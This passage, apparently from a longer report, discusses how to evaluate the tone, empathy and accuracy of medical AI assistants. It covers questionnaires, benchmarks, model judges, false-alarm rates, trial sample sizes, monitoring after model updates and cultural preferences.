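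Cooperative patients made up 53% of the scenarios, so an overall average could hide poor replies to the other types. Simulated patients also write more tidily than real ones. Clinicians who checked the conversations found them mostly realistic, but noticed that some simulated patients used phrases such as "crisis level symptoms". Real users in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* sent single words and changed the subject without explanation. A test set should therefore include real messages, with their spelling mistakes. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) used 400 unedited questions from YouTube comments about eye conditions.

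Native speakers should write the tests for each language instead of translating English ones. A test in English can't show whether an assistant would use the right form of "you" in German.

### Accuracy and tone scored on the same replies

Making a model warmer can make some answers worse, so testing accuracy and tone on separate samples could miss replies that are kind but wrong. If 95% of replies in one sample are accurate and 95% in another have a suitable tone, the share with both could be anywhere from 90% to 95%. Scoring each reply for both shows whether the errors are mainly in the kindest replies.

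An assistant can converse well and still show poor medical judgement. In Vatanparvar and colleagues' tests, every conversation with Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on conversational quality, but only 36% passed on triage, which covers asking about symptoms and recommending the right level of care. The benchmark also combines its six scores into a total, and conversational quality makes up about 11% of it. If the conversation score fell from best to worst, the total would drop by only 0.43 points on a five-point scale. A clinic should inspect each score separately, as Vatanparvar and colleagues advise.

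Accuracy scores can also miss omissions. Bulla and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it contained nothing clinically wrong, even if it left out details. A separate completeness score measured whether the answer addressed the user's explicit questions. The reassurance-only reply about blood pressure could score well on both, because the patient never asked whether stopping was dangerous. Clinicians should therefore list in advance any warning or correction the reply must contain for each test conversation.

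Separate graders should score accuracy and tone, or the same graders should score them on different days. The Mayo clinicians worried that judging one quality first would influence their judgement of the next. A grader who has just found a dangerous error may be less likely to rate the reply as kind.

### Questionnaires, coding schemes and benchmarks

Existing instruments cover parts of this, but most of them measure how much warmth a reply contains and can't identify when it is unwelcome.

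The CARE scale is the best-established patient questionnaire. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* lists its ten questions, which include how good the doctor was at "really listening", "explaining things clearly" and "making a plan of action with you". Patients score each from 1 to 5. *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients* gives the scale's internal reliability as 0.93 out of 1, which means that patients answer the ten questions very consistently, but doesn't show that the questions suit an assistant.

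Researchers developed CARE for face-to-face consultations, so *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* used it only as a guide for rating written replies and not as a formal score. Patients can answer "does not apply", and a clinic can count those answers to check how well CARE suits its assistant. Many patients who had received only a reminder would probably choose that answer for "letting you tell your story". CARE also has no question about feeling patronised or doubting that the concern was sincere. A clinic could add "Did any message talk down to you?" and ask patients to point to the message.

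Coding schemes rely on trained readers, so they can pick up problems that patients don't report. The scheme in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* comes from assessments of people applying to medical school. It covers sensitivity, hostility, intrusiveness and structure, which includes asking relevant questions in a sensible order. Tests of tone can easily overlook structure, but a patient may take a well-chosen question as better evidence of attention than a sympathetic sentence. So far the researchers have applied the text version to only twelve conversations.

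The Chatbot Compassion Quotient, a University of Cambridge tool described in *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), is much quicker. It has nine prompts about situations such as delivering difficult news or calming a frustrated person. Thirty people rated the compassion of replies from two chatbots and from healthcare professionals. Both chatbots averaged 4.1 out of 5, and the professionals averaged 2.6. Longer replies usually scored higher.

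The quotient is a poor test of a medical assistant. Each prompt gets a single reply, some prompts concern education or customer service, and nobody scores accuracy. More compassion always counts as better, so saying "I was so worried" would probably raise an assistant's score. The chatbots' replies also date from January 2024, so the results don't describe current models.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, scores communication, among other qualities. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote the benchmark's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Vatanparvar and colleagues report that only 14% of the criteria are reusable across conversations, so a clinic couldn't simply apply the rest to its own messages. Points gained on one criterion can make up for points lost on another, so a thorough answer can score well despite a patronising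 sentence.

A newer version, *HealthBench Professional*, covers clinicians' conversations with ChatGPT, so it reveals little about how a model talks to patients. *PatientAgentBench* suits a clinic better. Its criteria, which apply to every conversation, penalise "presumptuous empathy", or sympathy that assumes feelings the patient hasn't expressed. Qwen3-Next-80B failed nearly a third of its conversations on conversational quality, largely because phrases such as "You've got this" made the medical advice hard to find. However, the conversational quality score also covers length, clarity and the pacing of questions, so a clinic looking for false warmth would have to score that criterion separately.

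### Model judges, clinicians and patients

Clinicians do not have time to read thousands of replies, so developers increasingly use language models as judges. A judge receives the conversation and the criteria and returns a score. How closely its scores agree with those of experts depends on what it is judging.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how models, communication experts and online workers judged 200 supportive conversations, using 21 questions about each reply's qualities. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's ratings of communication skills with those of human raters, including simulated patients.

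| Study | What the model judged | Agreement with clinicians or other human raters | Agreement among the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | All 21 questions (median) | κ 0.60 | κ 0.58 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Whether the reply encouraged the person to say more | κ 0.86 | κ 0.62 to 0.73 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Whether the reply dismissed emotions | κ 0.17 | κ 0.35 to 0.51 |
| *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* | Communication skills | ICC 0.75 | Best human rater: ICC 0.78 |
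| Vatanparvar and colleagues | Conversational quality, five levels | 93% within one point | 63% to 93% within one point, across six qualities |

Judges agree more easily about something visible in the text, such as a question that invites the person to say more. Bulla and colleagues gave their model judges similarly concrete definitions of empathy. A score of 1 meant dismissive, blaming or insensitive wording, 2 meant neutral and respectful wording, and 3 meant explicit emotional support. They said a 2 could be entirely appropriate for a factual question. Under these definitions, though, even a false claim of worry would have to score a 3. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, describes a study of online therapy in which detailed guidelines raised the average correlation between models' and humans' scores by about 24%, though the best correlation was still only about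 0.50.

The 93% figure counts any score within one point of the clinician's as agreement, which is more lenient than it looks. A judge that gave every conversation a 4 would meet that standard whenever a clinician gave a 3, 4 or 5. Vatanparvar and colleagues partly guarded against this by choosing more conversations with very high or low scores for the comparison.

The κ of 0.17 is the most worrying result for a clinic, because dismissing a patient's emotions is close to bluntness. Dismissive replies may have been rare, which tends to lower κ, but the experts agreed with one another considerably better on the same replies. When Casino and colleagues asked models to classify their own replies, the models often labelled as "normal" the replies written for the lowest emotional levels, which call for harsh or blunt wording. Model judges may therefore recognise warmth more reliably than its absence.

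A model judge can also give full marks to polite replies that don't satisfy people. *EmplifAI* (2026), which presents a collection of Japanese medical dialogues, examines the replies on which the model judge and human raters disagreed most. The judge gave 5 out of 5 to replies that were polite, positive and constructive, while the human raters looked for validation of the patient's emotions and rated the same replies very differently.

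Model judges also tend to prefer text written by models. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to grade replies from the Mayo care team and from a bot built on GPT-4, all three scored the bot's replies about two points higher out of 20. The clinicians preferred the bot for empathy and the care team for everything else. In *PatientAgentBench*, the two judges were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which also came first and second among the models tested. They may well have been the best, but a clinic choosing between models should use a judge from a different company.

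A model judge that is biased towards models can still score them lower than people do. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of emergency triage tools, the model judge gave one tool an average of 4.54, while clinicians gave it 5.75. The judge's scores agreed only weakly with those of non-clinicians, even when it had a clinician's answer for comparison.

Patients' own judgements are the hardest to predict. Some of the people in Kumar and colleagues' study rated the replies they received. On six of the nine qualities they rated, online workers' scores matched theirs better than experts' scores did (median κ 0.33 versus 0.11). This may simply be because recipients and workers were both generous, as Kumar and colleagues point out. But a model that matches experts well may still be poor at predicting how patients feel.

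In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), some users of an exercise-coaching chatbot rated the version designed to lack empathy as the most empathic. A model judge, given 237 of the conversations, scored that version significantly lower than the others, which matched the design. A clinic needs both kinds of rating, because a model judge can check whether the wording follows the criteria, but only patients can report how it felt.

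*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a model judge separately on each criterion, citing a study in which the best of five models matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. For tone, the judge should be compared with patients as well as clinicians. It might prove reliable for finding pet names but not for deciding whether a joke was cruel.

### How often a flag is correct

Even a good automated grader produces mostly false alarms when the failure is rare. Suppose 2% of replies are condescending and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 1,000 replies, it would correctly flag 18 of the 20 condescending ones but also flag 49 of the 980 acceptable ones.

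| Out of 10,000 replies | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 condescending | 180 | 20 |
| 9,800 acceptable | 490 | 9,310 |

Of the grader's 670 flags, 180 are correct, or about 27%. The grader still judges 94.9% of all replies correctly, but one that never flagged anything would judge 98% correctly. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that a grader can find a rare failure. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study in which models agreed with human annotators on 68% to 99% of judgements about medical answers, but such figures mean little without the failure rate.

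The assumed sensitivity and specificity are realistic for a well-tested grader. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared a model's judgements with physicians' on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an assistant. The published figures imply that the model caught 90.2% of incorrect answers and passed 94.6% of correct ones. But the model was judging correctness, and a grader of condescension may do worse.

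The flags are still useful, because a person can read the 670 flagged replies instead of all 10,000. If two graders made independent mistakes, requiring both to flag a reply would raise the share of correct flags to 87%, but it would miss 38 condescending replies instead of 20. Two models are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

A grader's performance on a test set can also give false confidence. If researchers add enough condescending replies to make up 20% of the set, 82% of the same grader's flags will be correct. Adding them helps measure sensitivity, because condescending replies are scarce in ordinary use, but the clinic needs to recalculate the share of correct flags using the rate of condescending replies in its own deployment.

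### A randomised comparison in use

Once an assistant passes these tests, a trial can compare two acceptable tones. Assigning patients to an insulting tone would be wrong and unnecessary. A clinic could compare plain messages with the same messages plus a sentence that acknowledges the patient's difficulty. Both groups should get the same medical content from the same model, ideally settled before the model applies the tone. Clinicians should check a sample of messages from each group, because changing the tone instructions can also change the advice.

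A small preliminary study can measure how people rate an assistant. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) had 130 people ask two assistants about their own health concerns, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants found the one that asked more clarifying questions more helpful and better tailored to them, though its screen layout also differed. They were told not to act on the answers, so the study couldn't measure adherence. A trial of adherence should also give each patient only one tone, because someone offended by the first tone may still be annoyed after switching to the second.

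Adherence takes far more patients than ratings. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, an SMD of 0.5 in ratings requires:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63

To detect a rise in adherence from 60% to 65%, the calculation is:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470

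With 63 patients per group, the margin of error for the difference in adherence would be about 17 percentage points, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that tone has no effect. Detecting a gain of two points, from 60% to 62%, would take about 9,300 patients per group. A single clinic can't recruit that many, but a pharmacy chain or a group of health systems could.

Evaluators should measure adherence with refill records or electronic monitors, not with what patients tell the assistant. The analysis should include everyone assigned to a tone, even patients who mute the messages on the first day, because leaving them out would make an irritating tone look better than it is.

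Dropout is worth measuring separately, by counting patients who opt out, block the assistant or leave its messages unread for 30 days. A rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 patients per group to detect, so a trial large enough to measure adherence would have a good chance of finding it. An unread message doesn't prove that a patient is annoyed, since some patients read the preview on their phone, but random assignment should make such patients equally common in both groups.

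Calibrated trust is harder to measure, because nobody should deliberately send patients wrong advice. Researchers could invite a random sample from each group to judge advice written for fictional patients in the tone that group has been receiving. Half the advice would be wrong, and participants would get the correct answer straight afterwards. Researchers should report the share of correct advice and the share of wrong advice that participants would follow. This measures judgement about someone else, but it is safer than waiting to see who acts on a real error.

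Asking patients whether they trust an assistant doesn't show how well they decide when to rely on it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomised 500 people to read either a standard disclaimer or fuller explanations of the risks of language models. The fuller explanations lowered trust in the models' health information by 0.45 standard deviations but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on it. An increase in confidence still wouldn't have shown that they made better decisions.

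Results by patient group can reveal harm that the average hides. If a new tone raised adherence by five points in 80% of patients and lowered it by ten points in the rest, the average would still rise by two points. Studies of models' replies suggest some groups to check. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), replies to patients with a medical education scored lower for empathy than replies to patients with a high-school education. In *PatientAgentBench*, nine of the ten models received their lowest score for clinical helpfulness with transgender patients. The differences were small, and clinicians had not yet reviewed whether they had a medical reason.

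Before the trial begins, researchers should choose a few groups to compare, such as older patients, those with limited literacy and those using a second language. A trial needs about four times as many patients to detect a five-point difference in effect between two equal-sized groups as it does to detect a five-point effect overall. Researchers running smaller trials can report the results by group as estimates to check later, but shouldn't use them to choose a tone for each group.

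Researchers should also set stopping rules before the study begins, and a committee independent of the assistant's developers should apply them. If researchers check the results five times and stop whenever the p-value falls below 5%, they have about a 14% chance of declaring a difference when none exists. Trials commonly address this by stopping early for benefit only if the evidence is very strong, such as a p-value below 0.1%. Stopping for harm can require less evidence. A pattern of missing warnings should end the use of a tone immediately, and a clear rise in dropout should at least pause recruitment. High satisfaction does not justify stopping early, because patients may also be trusting wrong advice more.

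### Monitoring after a model update

A trial's result applies to the model that the patients used. An update can change an assistant's tone even if the clinic hasn't changed its instructions. Before switching, the clinic should run the old and new versions on the same test conversations and compare the replies in pairs. It should keep one set of conversations fixed to compare results over time, and regularly add new conversations outside that set in case developers have tuned the assistant to the old ones.

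Pairs of this kind are difficult for model judges. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, two model judges ranked replies similarly when comparing physicians' writing with a model's, but disagreed more when a model had written both. People should therefore read a sample of the pairs, including some that the judges rate as equal.

Counting flags in live conversations is not a very sensitive way to detect changes in tone. The grader in the worked example flags 6.7% of replies when 2% are condescending. If an update doubled the share of condescending replies to 4%, the flag rate would rise only to 8.4%. Detecting that rise with 80% power would take about 3,800 replies from each version.

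The grader's error rate can also change. If the new version of the assistant writes in a style that lowers the grader's specificity from 95% to 93%, the flag rate rises to 8.7% with no increase in condescension. A clinic that sees a rise should have people read some of the newly flagged replies before concluding that the assistant has become more condescending. The clinic should also use the same grader throughout the comparison. If the grader has to change, the new one should regrade the old replies.

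A single reply that comforts a patient but omits an essential warning is enough reason to investigate, even without a statistical test. The clinic should be able to return to the previous version while it investigates. Dropout and complaints after the update can reveal problems that the test conversations missed, especially if the clinic examines them by patients' language and age.

### Culture and personal preference

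A reasonable objection is that a fixed standard imposes one culture's manners on everyone. Using a first name can be friendly in one place and rude in another, and some older people like the pet names that others find insulting. Evaluation instruments have this problem too. *Empathy AI in healthcare* acknowledges that culture affects how people express and experience empathy, yet its raters all came from Britain and the United States. *ClinConsensus* describes HealthBench as English-authored, with no coverage of guidelines specific to China.

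Local testing answers part of the objection. In *Adaptation of the Consultation and Relational Empathy Measure to Turkish*, Erzurumlu, Özçelik and colleagues (2025) translated the CARE scale, had it translated back to check the meaning, and tested it with 300 hospital patients. A clinic should treat its tone criteria the same way, asking speakers of each language which forms of address and softening phrases are respectful. Separate standards for each country would not be enough, because preferences differed even on the single campus in Bangalore.

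Guessing a patient's preference from their group would repeat the mistake behind elderspeak. Casino and colleagues cite research suggesting that women tend to prefer more empathetic conversations and men more direct ones. An assistant that assumed this of every patient would annoy many people of both sexes. It is better to ask patients how they want to be addressed and how much detail they want, and to let them change their minds. Graders can then judge a reply against the patient's choice, and not mark "dear" as condescending when the patient has asked for it.

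Preference should have limits, because the Indian health workers liked the peer voice best and accepted nearly all of its wrong advice. A patient can reasonably choose a chatty or a formal assistant, but the clinic should hold both to the same standard of accuracy and include the same warnings in each.
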